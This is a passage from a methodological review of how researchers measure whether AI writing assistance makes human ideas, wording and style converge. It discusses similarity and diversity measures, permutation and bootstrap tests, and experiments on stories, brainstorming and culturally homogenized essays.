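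It is also hard to tell what else a CLIP score measures. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) found that simple image statistics explained only a limited part of the gap between human and AI paintings. According to the study, scores based on models like CLIP may not match human visual judgment.

*StyleJudge* (Lokesh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic scores with 728 human ratings of images that an AI had redrawn in styles such as mosaic and Impressionism. The correlation with the ratings was 0.168 for CLIP similarity, 0.041 for a score based on texture statistics (Gram-matrix loss), and −0.404 for LPIPS, which measures how different two images look.

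These figures are a reason to be cautious about using such scores to measure style, but they don't show how well the scores would work in a study of convergence. People rated how well each image had taken on a style, rather than how similar two artists' works were. LPIPS did badly partly because the researchers gave higher scores to images that stayed close to the original, which penalized strong restyling. The ratings may also have been unreliable, since two raters' scores in a small pilot had a correlation of only 0.25. CSD, a model designed to compare images by style, should suit the task better than CLIP, but researchers would still need to check it against human ratings.

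### Features of music

A solo piano cover of a rock song keeps the melody but changes the instruments and often the rhythm. *MERIT* (Roy, Liang and Herremans, 2026) uses this example to explain why a single similarity score describes music poorly. Common audio embeddings, such as CLAP and MERT, combine melody, rhythm and timbre (the character of a sound, such as a piano's or a guitar's) into one score.

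Roy and colleagues built a separate score for each of the three. When the task was to pick which of two clips matched a third in melody, their melody score was right 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 78.5 percent for CLAP. But many of those clips came from a music generator that the researchers had also used to make the training data. On real cover songs, the melody score was right only 63.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent for the rhythm score. Separate scores are a good idea, but researchers shouldn't assume that each one measures only the feature it is named for.

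Listeners can help decide which features matter. In *Investigation of perceptual music similarity focusing on each instrumental part* (2025), people chose which of two pieces was more similar to a third, overall and in individual features such as melody. For full mixes, their overall choice matched their choice for melody 82.8 percent of the time, for rhythm 82.0 percent and for timbre 74.3 percent. A study that measured only timbre could therefore miss much of what makes songs sound alike. Researchers can also use listeners' judgments to test an embedding. *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings* (2025) compares the distances between sounds in an embedding with listeners' ratings of the same pairs.

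### Matching features to the question

| Question | Features to compare | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do people have the same ideas? | Key points, sentence-level matching | Broad labels that treat different ideas as one |
| Do they use the same phrases? | BLEU, ROUGE-L, repeated runs of words | Names and terms supplied by the prompt |
| Is their prose alike? | Function words, parts of speech, sentence lengths, a style embedding tested against same-topic decoys | Differences in length, traces of content |
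| Do their documents look alike? | Length, paragraphs, headings, lists | A template or the conventions of a genre |
| Do their images share a visual manner? | Style-specific image measures, human ratings | Shared subject matter |
| Does their music sound alike? | Separate scores for melody, rhythm and timbre | One overall score that hides which feature changed |

Researchers should choose their main features before they see the results. Someone who tests 25 unrelated measures at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect about one to look significant even if AI had no effect.

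Reporting each feature separately also helps. Researchers don't agree on what informality consists of, so *How Did Writing Change At CHI* gives separate results for features such as self-mention and passive voice. A single informality score could stay the same even if writers became more alike in one feature and less alike in another.

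## Calculating spread and testing the difference

After choosing which features to compare, researchers have to summarize the spread of each group of works in one number, then decide whether the gap between two groups is larger than chance would produce. A poor choice at either step can lead to a false finding of convergence or hide real convergence.

### Six measures of spread

The table shows how to calculate each measure for a group of *n* works.

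| Measure | Calculation | Change if works converge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | Average similarity over all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs | Rises |
| Centroid similarity | Similarity of each work to the average embedding of the others, averaged over all works | Rises |
| Variance of a style score | Sum of (score − group average)², divided by *n* − 1 | Falls |
| Compression ratio | Size of all the texts joined together, divided by their size after compression | Rises |
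| Self-BLEU | BLEU score of each text against the others, averaged over all texts | Rises |
| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by *n* | Falls |

Mean pairwise similarity is the expected similarity between two works picked at random. Its main weakness is that very different collections can have the same average. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with 16 points in a square. The average distance between points is 0.71 when they form an even grid, but 0.91 when four points sit on top of each other at each corner. By this measure, four copies each of four very different essays could count as more varied than 16 different essays.

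The variance of a style score, such as average sentence length, is easy to interpret but measures only one feature. One extreme writer can dominate it. It can also shrink just because the average approaches a limit. For example, if an assistant removes nearly all contractions, every writer's contraction rate will be close to zero.

The compression ratio measures repeated wording, but it doesn't separate repetition within an essay from repetition between essays. It also depends on the order of the texts, because gzip, a common compression program, detects repeats only within about 32,000 characters, or roughly 15 essays of 375 words. Some researchers divide the compressed size by the original size and others do the reverse, so readers should check which definition is used.

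Like BLEU, Self-BLEU misses ideas that texts share but express in different words. Some versions compare each text with all the others at once, so a text in a larger group has more chances of a match.

### How the average vector is linked to pairwise similarity

Mean pairwise similarity and centroid similarity are closely linked for embeddings of length 1. The cosine similarity of two such embeddings is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

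Let **m** be the average of the *n* embeddings and *s* the mean pairwise similarity. The squared length of **m** is the dot product of **m** with itself, which is the sum of all *n*² dot products between embeddings, divided by *n*². Of these, *n* compare a work with itself and equal 1. The other *n*(*n* − 1) compare different works and average *s*. So:

|**m**|² = (*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*s*) / *n*² = 1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *s*

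Embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel out when averaged, so the more alike the works are, the longer the average vector is.

The variances of all the numbers in the embeddings add up to exactly 1 − *s*.

The dot product of a work with the average of the others also averages *s*, but centroid similarity is a cosine, so it divides that product by the length of the average. In a large group, the result is close to the square root of *s*. The average centroid similarities of 0.421 and 0.457 that Dong and Yakura reported for native speakers' metaphors would therefore correspond to mean pairwise similarities of roughly 0.18 and 0.21.

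This division makes centroid similarity depend on group size. If every pair of essays has a similarity of 0.5, centroid similarity is 0.61 in a group of four and 0.70 in a group of 100.

### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) adapts a measure that ecologists use to count species. A forest with ten equally common species has a diversity of 10, while one dominated by a single species has a diversity close to 1, however many rare species it contains. The Vendi score measures the diversity of a collection of works in a similar way, but doesn't require anyone to sort them into categories first.

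To calculate it, researchers put the similarities in a table with one row and one column per work, divide every entry by *n*, and then find the table's eigenvalues, which are *n* numbers that add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue is the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction. One eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0 if the works are all identical, while each is 1/*n* if the works are entirely dissimilar. The formula turns these shares into an effective number of works.

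Suppose all pairs among four essays have the same similarity, *s*. One eigenvalue is then (1 + 3*s*)/4 and the other three are (1 − *s*)/4.

| Similarity of every pair | Eigenvalues | −Σ λ ln λ | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.074 | 2.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.588 | 1.80 |

The four essays are as varied as about three entirely different ones at a similarity of 0.5, and fewer than two at 0.8. The largest eigenvalue in each row is also the squared length of the average vector.

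Friedman and Dieng point out that average similarity becomes less sensitive as a collection gets more varied. Suppose a large collection contains *k* entirely different stories, each copied the same number of times. Its average dissimilarity is about 1 − 1/*k*, which rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when *k* goes from two to four, but only from 0.975 to 0.98 when *k* goes from 40 to 50. The Vendi score of such a collection is *k*.

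The standard Vendi score gives little weight to rare kinds of work. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, therefore introduced a family of scores with an adjustable setting, *q*:

Vendi score of order *q* = (Σ λ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

The standard score is the limit as *q* approaches 1, and smaller values of *q* give more weight to rare works. For a collection of 97 identical essays and three that are entirely different from them and from each other, the standard score is only 1.18. At *q* = 0.1 the score is 3.25, much closer to the actual number of distinct essays, which is four. Since AI assistance might eliminate unusual works first, it makes sense to report both scores.

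The Vendi score also depends on group size. Eight essays with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair score 4.65, compared with 2.93 for four. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) used a Gaussian similarity function and found that scores were still rising at 20,000 images. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that scores level off when the similarity function has a finite number of dimensions, as cosine similarity between embeddings does. But a typical experiment has fewer writers than the embedding has dimensions, so its scores will usually still depend on the number of writers.

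### Which measures agree and which fail

Mironov and Prokhorenkova set out three requirements for a measure of diversity. It should increase whenever any two works move further apart, increase when a duplicate is replaced by something new, and not jump when works change slightly. None of the 14 existing measures they checked meets all three. Average distance does not meet the second requirement, as the points in the square show. The Vendi score does not meet it either, and can fall when a work moves away from all the others. In their example it drops from 1.941 to 1.916, but the works are more than a right angle apart, which would be unusual for answers to the same prompt.

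The two measures built to meet all three requirements take too long to compute for large collections. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) has since proved that another measure meets the requirements for points in Euclidean space, such as embeddings.

In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, released with a widely used toolkit, Shaib and colleagues compared measures on real news summaries. The compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most other scores based on repeated words, so reporting several of them adds little. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with the compression ratio, so it is a useful addition. The least useful measure was a version of mean pairwise similarity based on BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings. It barely varied between sources and showed no difference between human and AI summaries. Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting compression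 ratios for words and for parts of speech, Self-BLEU, and a score for repeated four-word phrases, always with the length of the texts.

They also applied the toolkit to the essays from Padmakumar and He's experiment, which averaged 370 to 375 words in every group. Higher scores mean more repetition.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio, words | 2.901 | 2.940 | 3.064 |
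| Compression ratio, parts of speech | 5.314 | 5.371 | 5.462 |
| Repeated four-word phrases | 5.873 | 5.911 | 5.966 |
| BERTScore similarity | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.631 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

All five scores put the groups in the same order. This makes it unlikely that the ranking is a quirk of one formula, but it doesn't rule out chance, because all five are calculated from the same essays.

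Su and colleagues ran a larger test of 21 embedding-based measures in October 2026. They distinguished three components of diversity, which for stories would be the number of different plots (variety), how evenly writers use them (balance) and how different the plots are from each other (disparity). For each component, they built sets of five collections of 10,000 items each, in which only that component increased from one collection to the next. They checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. Some collections consisted of simulated points and others of sentences from Wikipedia.

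No measure responded to just one component. On the Wikipedia sentences, the average correlation with the correct ranking was 0.88 for Graph Entropy, 0.82 for Chamfer distance (the average distance from each work to its nearest neighbor) and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, did much worse on real text than on simulated points. It was weak on variety with two embedding models, and its performance on balance depended on the model, weak with one and strong with the other. Su and colleagues advise against using it, and recommend Graph Entropy to researchers who want only one measure.

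That recommendation doesn't suit studies of convergence well. To calculate Graph Entropy, researchers divide each work's distances to the others by their total, find the entropy of the resulting shares, and add up the entropies for all works. Dividing by the total removes the overall scale, so four essays in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5 get the same Graph Entropy, 4.39, as four in which every pair has a similarity of 0.8. If AI pulled every writer towards the same style by the same proportion, Graph Entropy would not change.

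Mean pairwise similarity would detect this kind of convergence easily. The benchmark also used thousands of sentences on 10 to 50 topics, whereas most experiments compare a hundred or so longer texts on one prompt. Researchers can reasonably report both mean pairwise similarity and the Vendi score, and look at individual works if the two measures give conflicting results.

### Why pairs are not independent

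A group of 100 works has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs but only 100 writers. If one writer submits a very strange story, the similarity falls in all 99 pairs that include it. An ordinary significance test on the pairs would treat this as 99 separate pieces of evidence.

Treating pairs of works as independent can make the standard error, the typical error due to chance in who took part, much too small. Suppose 100 works form 4,950 pairs, and the pairs' similarities have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of their average similarity would be 0.10/√4,950, or about 0.0014. But some works are more typical than others, so pairs that share a work are not independent. If the works' average similarities to the rest of the group have a standard deviation of 0.03, the true standard error is about 2 × 0.03/√100, or 0.006. The ordinary test would make the result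 look over four times as precise as it is.

Some researchers first calculate one score for each work. Hosanagar and Ahn, for example, scored each story by its similarity to the others in its group, and reported an average of 0.647 for stories written without AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.642 to 0.653. This avoids counting thousands of pairs, but the scores still aren't independent, because each story affects every other story's score. In the example above, treating the 100 scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.003, half the correct value.

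### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. To compare writers with and without AI:

1. Calculate the mean pairwise similarity within each group, and subtract one from the other.
2. Put all the writers in one pool and randomly relabel them "AI" or "no AI", keeping the groups the same size as before.
3. Calculate the difference again with the new labels.
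4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Count how many shuffled differences are at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

The p-value is then:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled differences at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles)

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, uses this formula and explains that without the added 1, a test could report a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

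The test accounts for the dependence between pairs because it shuffles people between groups, so all of a person's similarities move together. In an experiment, random assignment justifies the shuffling because, if AI had no effect, each writer would have produced the same work in either group. In a field study, a small p-value shows only that the groups differ by more than chance would explain, and the difference may have causes other than AI.

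If each person writes once with AI and once without, researchers should randomly swap the labels on that person's two works instead of shuffling labels across the whole group.

Kumar and colleagues compared the main points of essays using a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles. Average similarity was 0.748 for people with one AI assistant and 0.735 for people without AI (p = 0.033). This is modest evidence, since the experiment's three groups allowed three comparisons, and the simplest correction for this would multiply the p-value by three, to about 0.10.

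### The bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how large the difference might plausibly be. It imitates running the study again with different people:

1. From each group, draw as many creators as it contains, putting each one back after drawing so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all the works by each creator drawn.
3. Calculate the mean pairwise similarity of each new group, leaving out pairs that compare a work with itself.
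4. Record the difference between the groups.
5. Repeat many times. The middle 95 percent of the differences gives a 95 percent confidence interval.

Leaving out self-comparisons matters because each has a similarity of 1. In a group of 100 works with an average similarity of 0.40, including self-comparisons would raise the average by about 0.006, as much as the standard error in the earlier example.

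Resampling pairs instead of people would bring back the original problem. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a study of AI search and news reading, also resamples people, keeping each reader's articles, answers and searches together.

### Unequal groups and several prompts

A larger group's mean pairwise similarity is more precise but not systematically higher or lower. But centroid similarity, the Vendi score and Graph Entropy all change with group size, so researchers using them can repeatedly draw equal numbers of works from each group and average the results. Kumar and colleagues did something similar, drawing 15 essays at a time from each combination of group and prompt.

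When a study uses several prompts, researchers should compare works only with others from the same prompt. Suppose pairs from the same prompt have an average similarity of 0.70 and pairs from different prompts average 0.11, close to the medians that Schaeffer and colleagues found. A group split evenly between two prompts would average about 0.41 overall, while a group split 80 to 20 would average about 0.51 because more of its pairs share a prompt. The second group would seem to have converged even if AI had no effect.

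To avoid this, researchers can calculate the difference between groups for each prompt and average the differences, giving each prompt equal weight. If they weighted by the number of pairs, a prompt with twice as many writers would count about four times as much. A permutation test should also shuffle labels only within each prompt. A result from just a few prompts may not apply to other prompts, even if it is precise.

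### How length can imitate convergence

Mean pairwise similarity is nearly the squared length of the average vector, so anything all the embeddings share raises the similarity. With some embedding models, that includes text length.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, demonstrated this by cutting 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. The average similarity of the same comments depended on how many words they kept:

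| Embedding model | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |

The score from a third model, mpnet, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. An earlier study by Liu used DeBERTa and reported that conservatives' comments became more alike by 0.0081 after late 2022, relative to their previous trend. Cutting comments to different lengths changed the DeBERTa score by eight times that amount.

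Liu and Shu then tested how much comment length could explain the earlier result. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any connection to its author, topic or date. The replacement comments reproduced 81 percent of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer statistically significant with any of the three models.

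Length may not be the only reason embeddings of long texts crowd together. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that the main cause is that the texts move between different meanings, which the model then averages. Whatever the cause, researchers who cannot keep lengths similar can run Liu and Shu's replacement test and report its result next to the main result.

Some other corrections are risky. To remove what all the embeddings share, researchers sometimes subtract the overall average embedding and then rescale each result to a length of 1. Liu and Shu tried this on Doshi and Hauser's stories. Before the correction, stories by writers who saw one AI idea were more alike than stories written without AI, but afterwards they appeared less alike, and this held for all three embedding models. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, so subtracting it left short vectors,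 and rescaling them exaggerated the small differences between the stories.

### Levene's test for a single style score

If a study measures style with one score per person, the analysis doesn't involve pairs, and researchers can compare the variances of the groups with Levene's test. They calculate how far each person's score is from their group's average, ignoring the sign, and test whether these distances are larger on average in one group. A common variant, the Brown–Forsythe test, uses distances from the group median, which makes it more reliable when a few scores are extreme.

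Suppose five people in each group have these average sentence lengths, in words:

| Group | Sentence lengths | Distances from the group average | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 | 8, 4, 0, 4, 8 | 4.8 |
| AI | 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.2 |

Both groups average 18 words, so a test comparing only the averages would show no difference. The variance without AI is 16 times the variance with AI, yet Levene's test gives an *F* statistic of 5.4 and a p-value just under 0.05, which is barely significant. Detecting a smaller, more realistic change in variance takes many more writers.

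If people contribute several texts each, researchers should average each person's scores before running the test.

### Making a small difference readable

Few readers will know whether a rise from 0.735 to 0.748 is large. Researchers can express it in several more meaningful ways:

- **As a reduction in distance.** Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives distances of 0.265 and 0.252, a fall of about 5 percent.
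- **In standard deviations.** Liu and Shu express Doshi and Hauser's result for writers who saw one AI idea as 0.56 standard deviations of the scores of stories written without AI.
- **As a share of the way to AI-only output.** If unassisted stories have an average similarity of 0.40, assisted stories 0.43 and AI-only stories 0.60, assisted stories have moved 15 percent of the way.
- **As an effective number of works.** A fall in the Vendi score from 2.93 to 1.80 means that the collection has about 39 percent less variety.
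- **As a comparison of random pairs.** If the similarities of pairs have a standard deviation of 0.10 and follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.013 means that a random AI-assisted pair is more alike than a random unassisted pair about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI had no effect.

Printing a pair of works from each group, chosen because their similarity is close to the group's average, also lets readers judge whether they would notice the difference.

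## Randomized experiments on writing

In most randomized experiments on writing, people with AI help produced more similar work than people without it. The evidence is stronger for ideas than for wording or style.

### Story ideas

Doshi and Hauser randomly divided their 293 writers into three groups. One group of 95 had no AI, a second of 100 could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third of 98 could request up to five. Of the writers who could request an idea, 88.4 percent did so, and those in the five-idea group requested 2.55 on average.

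The 600 evaluators each read six stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. They rated each story's novelty and "usefulness", which combined how well the story suited teenagers and young adults with how likely it was to become a published book. Doshi and Hauser also calculated each story's centroid similarity and multiplied it by 100. The table shows how the groups with AI differed from the group without it.

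| Outcome | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Centroid similarity | +0.871 points | +0.718 points |
| Increase in similarity as a share of the control group's range | 10.7% | 8.9% |

Both increases in similarity were statistically significant. Their size is harder to judge, because the control group's range of 8.10 points depends only on its two most extreme stories. Liu and Shu calculated a difference of 0.56 standard deviations for the one-idea group, which is a better measure and suggests a moderate effect.

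Access to five ideas instead of one raised the ratings further but did little to restore variety. Stories in the five-idea group were about 0.15 points less alike than those in the one-idea group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of all the others in its group, including those on different topics. A jungle story could therefore have moved closer to the average by becoming more like other jungle stories or by having less to do with the jungle.

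The benefits went mainly to less creative writers. Before the experiment, everyone took a quick creativity test, listing ten words as different from each other as possible. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7 percent and usefulness by 11.5 percent, which brought their ratings level with those of high scorers, who gained little. This narrowing of ratings is separate from convergence, since two equally good stories can be completely different.

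### Anchoring on AI ideas

Doshi and Hauser also tested whether writers stayed close to the ideas they received. They compared each story with the first AI idea its writer had requested or, if the writer had requested none, with a random AI idea on the same topic. The average similarity was 82.85 out of 100 for writers without AI. Access to one idea raised it by 4.29 points, and access to five raised it by 4.11.

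*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), a study of how closely people follow AI suggestions, also uses unseen suggestions as a baseline. All participants write about a short story. The researchers compare what people wrote without AI to a suggestion that only other participants saw.

Writers who used AI ideas were probably more anchored to them than Doshi and Hauser's averages suggest. The averages include writers who could have requested an idea but didn't. They also leave out some anchoring in the five-idea group, because a story that closely followed the third idea would count as anchored only if it also resembled the first.

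This is good evidence that AI ideas influenced plots, but it provides little information about style, because such short ideas gave writers little AI prose to imitate.

### Brainstorming with a chatbot

Anderson and colleagues found no sign that people anchored on a chatbot's ideas and started to repeat themselves. They analyzed results from 33 people, each of whom used both ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and the Oblique Strategies cards, with eight minutes for each task. The tasks included making a jigsaw puzzle more engaging and imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak.

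People's ideas were closer to the average idea for the task when they used ChatGPT (a distance of 0.24) than when they used the cards (0.28; p = 0.038). Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave different people similar ideas but did not narrow individuals' thinking.

The experiment is only weak evidence of convergence. It was small, its p-value was close to 0.05, and the number of unique ideas did not differ significantly between the tools. People also wrote longer ideas with ChatGPT, and length alone raises similarity in some embedding models.

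About two-thirds of participants listed some ideas of their own before using ChatGPT. Their ideas were no more varied than those of participants who used it from the start, although the study could have missed a difference because the sample was so small.

A larger set of experiments led to a dispute about whether ChatGPT helps brainstorming. Lee and Chung (2024) randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, web searches or no help. The tasks were everyday challenges, such as choosing a gift for a teenager (Pett, 2025, *ChatGPT's Creative Side*). Each person submitted one idea, and raters found the ideas of ChatGPT users more creative. *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* (Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results from the original data and code, with effects ranging from 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations.

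In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalyzed Lee and Chung's data to measure how much the ideas differed from each other. Ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments, according to *New in Nature*, a summary by the Mack Institute, the Wharton research center where Meincke and Terwiesch work. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 45. The comparisons aren't independent, though, since there were about nine per experiment.

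In one task, people invented a toy that used a brick and a fan. Among ChatGPT users, 94 percent of ideas overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people without ChatGPT were all unique. Axios' *Study* (2025) adds that people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts, so outside help doesn't always make ideas converge.

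Lee and Chung's finding and the reanalysis can both be right. The disagreement is about whether to judge brainstorming by its individual ideas or by the whole collection.

The reanalysis is mostly about ideas, but there are hints that wording converged too. The nine toys shared a name, and Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports that ChatGPT users often gave overlapping answers in "strikingly similar language." But a name usually comes with the idea it describes, so people who copy a name may still write the rest in their own way.

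### When AI ideas add variety

AI ideas can also make a collection of ideas more varied, if people would otherwise have copied each other. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked 844 people to think of creative uses for objects such as a tire or a shoe. Participants first ranked example ideas and then submitted one of their own, which later participants in the same group could see as an example. The examples all came from people in the control group, while a few or many came from ChatGPT in the other groups.

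Ideas were more varied in the groups that saw many AI examples than in the control group. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum), the difference was 0.31 when the researchers labeled the examples as AI-generated and 0.26 when they didn't. Seeing only a few AI examples had little effect on variety. AI examples did not change how creative the ideas were, according to a computer model that predicts human ratings.

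Ideas in the control group became more alike over time, as participants built on what earlier participants had written. This did not happen in the groups that saw many AI examples. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas interrupted the process by giving people something different to build on.

The result is compatible with Doshi and Hauser's because the control groups were different. Doshi and Hauser's control group worked alone without AI, so they had no shared source of ideas. An AI system can reduce variety among people who work independently but increase it among people who are already influencing each other.

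Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants saw ideas that someone else had generated with ChatGPT, and they could not ask it for more or have it develop an idea. This is more like reading AI-generated posts online than writing with an assistant.

### Suggested phrases

An assistant that suggests text can affect wording more directly than one that only suggests ideas. Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to write essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order and on different topics. The experiment produced 100 essays for each of the three conditions.

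When writers pressed a key, the model offered five ways to continue the text. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They asked about nine times and accepted one about 70 percent of the time. Roughly a third of the characters in the finished essays came from the model.

To compare ideas, Padmakumar and He had another language model summarize each essay as a list of key points. They then measured the overlap between lists on the same topic with ROUGE-L:

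| How people wrote | Average key-point overlap |
|---|---|
| Alone | 0.1536 |
| With GPT-3 | 0.1578 |
| With InstructGPT | 0.1660 |

Overlap was 8 percent higher with InstructGPT than without AI, the only statistically significant increase. The tests somewhat overstated significance because they treated essays as independent even though each writer contributed several. But a permutation test also showed that the InstructGPT essays contained a smaller share of unique key points.

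The difference between the models seems to come from their suggestions. Writers used the two models about equally often, but InstructGPT's five suggestions were more similar to each other than GPT-3's were, with an average ROUGE-L of 0.20 compared with 0.11.

The key-point scores are weak evidence about style, because the summaries removed most of it. Padmakumar and He also counted repeated phrases, which is more direct evidence. About 0.9 percent of five-word phrases were repeats in essays people wrote alone, compared with 1.2 percent with GPT-3 and 2.3 percent with InstructGPT.

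Writers who used InstructGPT repeated each other's wording more than people who wrote alone, partly because many of the phrases they repeated came from the essay questions. For example, "selfish to pursue risky sports" appeared 11 times in their essays. Common phrases in the essays people wrote alone were more often generic, such as "but on the other hand".

Padmakumar and He recorded every keystroke, so they could separate the writers' own text from the model's. The phrases people typed themselves were about equally repetitive in all three kinds of essay, and the additional repetition came from text that InstructGPT supplied. People's own writing habits didn't seem to change, at least over a single session.

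GPT-3, InstructGPT and the version of ChatGPT that Anderson and colleagues tested are long out of date, but newer models have not eliminated the effect on ideas. Kumar and colleagues found a modest increase in the similarity of main points with models from 2026.

### Whose style people move towards

If an assistant's suggestions fit one culture better than another, people may also converge towards that culture's way of writing. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote in English about their favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks off, with a minimum of 50 words for each text.

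Agarwal and colleagues randomly gave some of the Indian and American participants an autocomplete tool based on GPT-4o. Whenever the writer paused, it suggested up to ten words, which the writer could accept by pressing Tab. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. On average, AI text made up 53 percent of the Indian participants' essays and 42 percent of the Americans'.

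With AI, the average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Essays also became more alike within each country. Because similarity is symmetric, these results can't show which country's essays moved towards the other's.

Agarwal and colleagues compared essays that people in India wrote with AI to essays that people in the United States wrote without it, and vice versa. AI brought the Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unassisted writing, and the American essays 0.12 standard deviations closer to the Indians' unassisted writing.

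This result is suggestive but has two problems. The Indian participants used more AI text, so they might have moved further even if the AI's style were equally close to both countries'. The researchers also treated pairs of essays as independent. Their main comparison between countries used 6,960 pairs from only 118 people, so its p-value is much too small, and the gap between 0.22 and 0.12 could be due to chance.

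A second test measured how accurately a computer program could identify a writer's country from an essay. Accuracy fell from 90.6 percent for essays written without AI to 83.5 percent for those written with it. The drop could be simply because fewer Indian participants wrote about Indian subjects when they had AI. An Indian public figure was the choice of 54 percent of those without AI and 44 percent of those with it. Three participants with AI chose sushi as their favorite food, while none without AI did.

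This is much less of a problem with the emails, because everyone was asking for the same thing. The program's accuracy on them fell from 82.9 percent without AI to 60.0 percent with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 percent of the time, since 36 of the 65 people with AI were Indian. AI had removed most of what the program used to tell the two groups apart.

The emails are some of the study's best evidence that style converged as well as content. But there were only 118 of them, and they don't test style alone, because people chose their own reasons for taking leave and the program used general-purpose embeddings.

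The vocabulary results show more clearly which group changed. Without AI, the Indian participants had a lower type-token ratio than the Americans, meaning they repeated words more. With AI, their ratio rose and no longer differed significantly from the Americans', which barely changed. Grammar corrections are unlikely to explain the convergence, because AI did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian essays.

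Some changes involved both content and style. One person writing about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and setting off firecrackers. Someone who used AI also mentioned the lamps and fireworks, but the AI supplied more general phrases about family gatherings, happiness and warmth. Agarwal and colleagues found that essays about biryani, a rice dish, similarly lost regional details and gained words like "rich" and "aromatic".

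Showing that AI moves people towards Western writing in general would require experiments in more countries. This study might also understate the effect for most Indians, because Indians who work on an international research site may know American culture unusually well.

### Separating ideas from expression

Dong and Yakura designed their 2026 experiment so that AI helped with different parts of the work. They asked 644 people for metaphors about experiences such as watching a terrible movie or living in a messy room. Each answer had the form "It feels like ___. This is because ___."

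In Dong and Yakura's experiment, one group received five complete answers from GPT-4o before writing. Another group wrote their own metaphors first and then received five possible explanations for them. Both groups could use, change or ignore the suggestions. Dong and Yakura compared each answer only with other answers about the same experience, which avoids the mixing of topics in Doshi and Hauser's study.

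The table shows the increase in centroid similarity compared with native English speakers who had no AI:

| Text compared | AI suggested metaphors and explanations | AI suggested explanations only |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | +0.036 (p < 0.001) | +0.007 (p = 0.516) |
| Metaphor and explanation | +0.028 (p = 0.019) | +0.046 (p < 0.001) |

The first row supports Doshi and Hauser's conclusion with more than twice as many writers and a newer model.

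The second row is weaker evidence of a common style than Dong and Yakura suggest. GPT-4o suggested whole explanations, so people could have borrowed its reasons as well as its wording. Suppose one person compares a boring class to a delayed train and another compares it to a long sermon. If both accept an explanation that time seemed to stop, their answers will become more alike in content even if their styles still differ. Dong and Yakura used a general-purpose embedding, which can't separate similarity in content from similarity in style.

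Baumler and colleagues' style-embedding result is stronger evidence about style, but their participants had more AI prose to remove than a short suggestion would introduce.

Using AI doesn't always make wording more alike, however: it had no such effect in Jo and Raghavan's story experiment.

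## Measuring convergence in published writing

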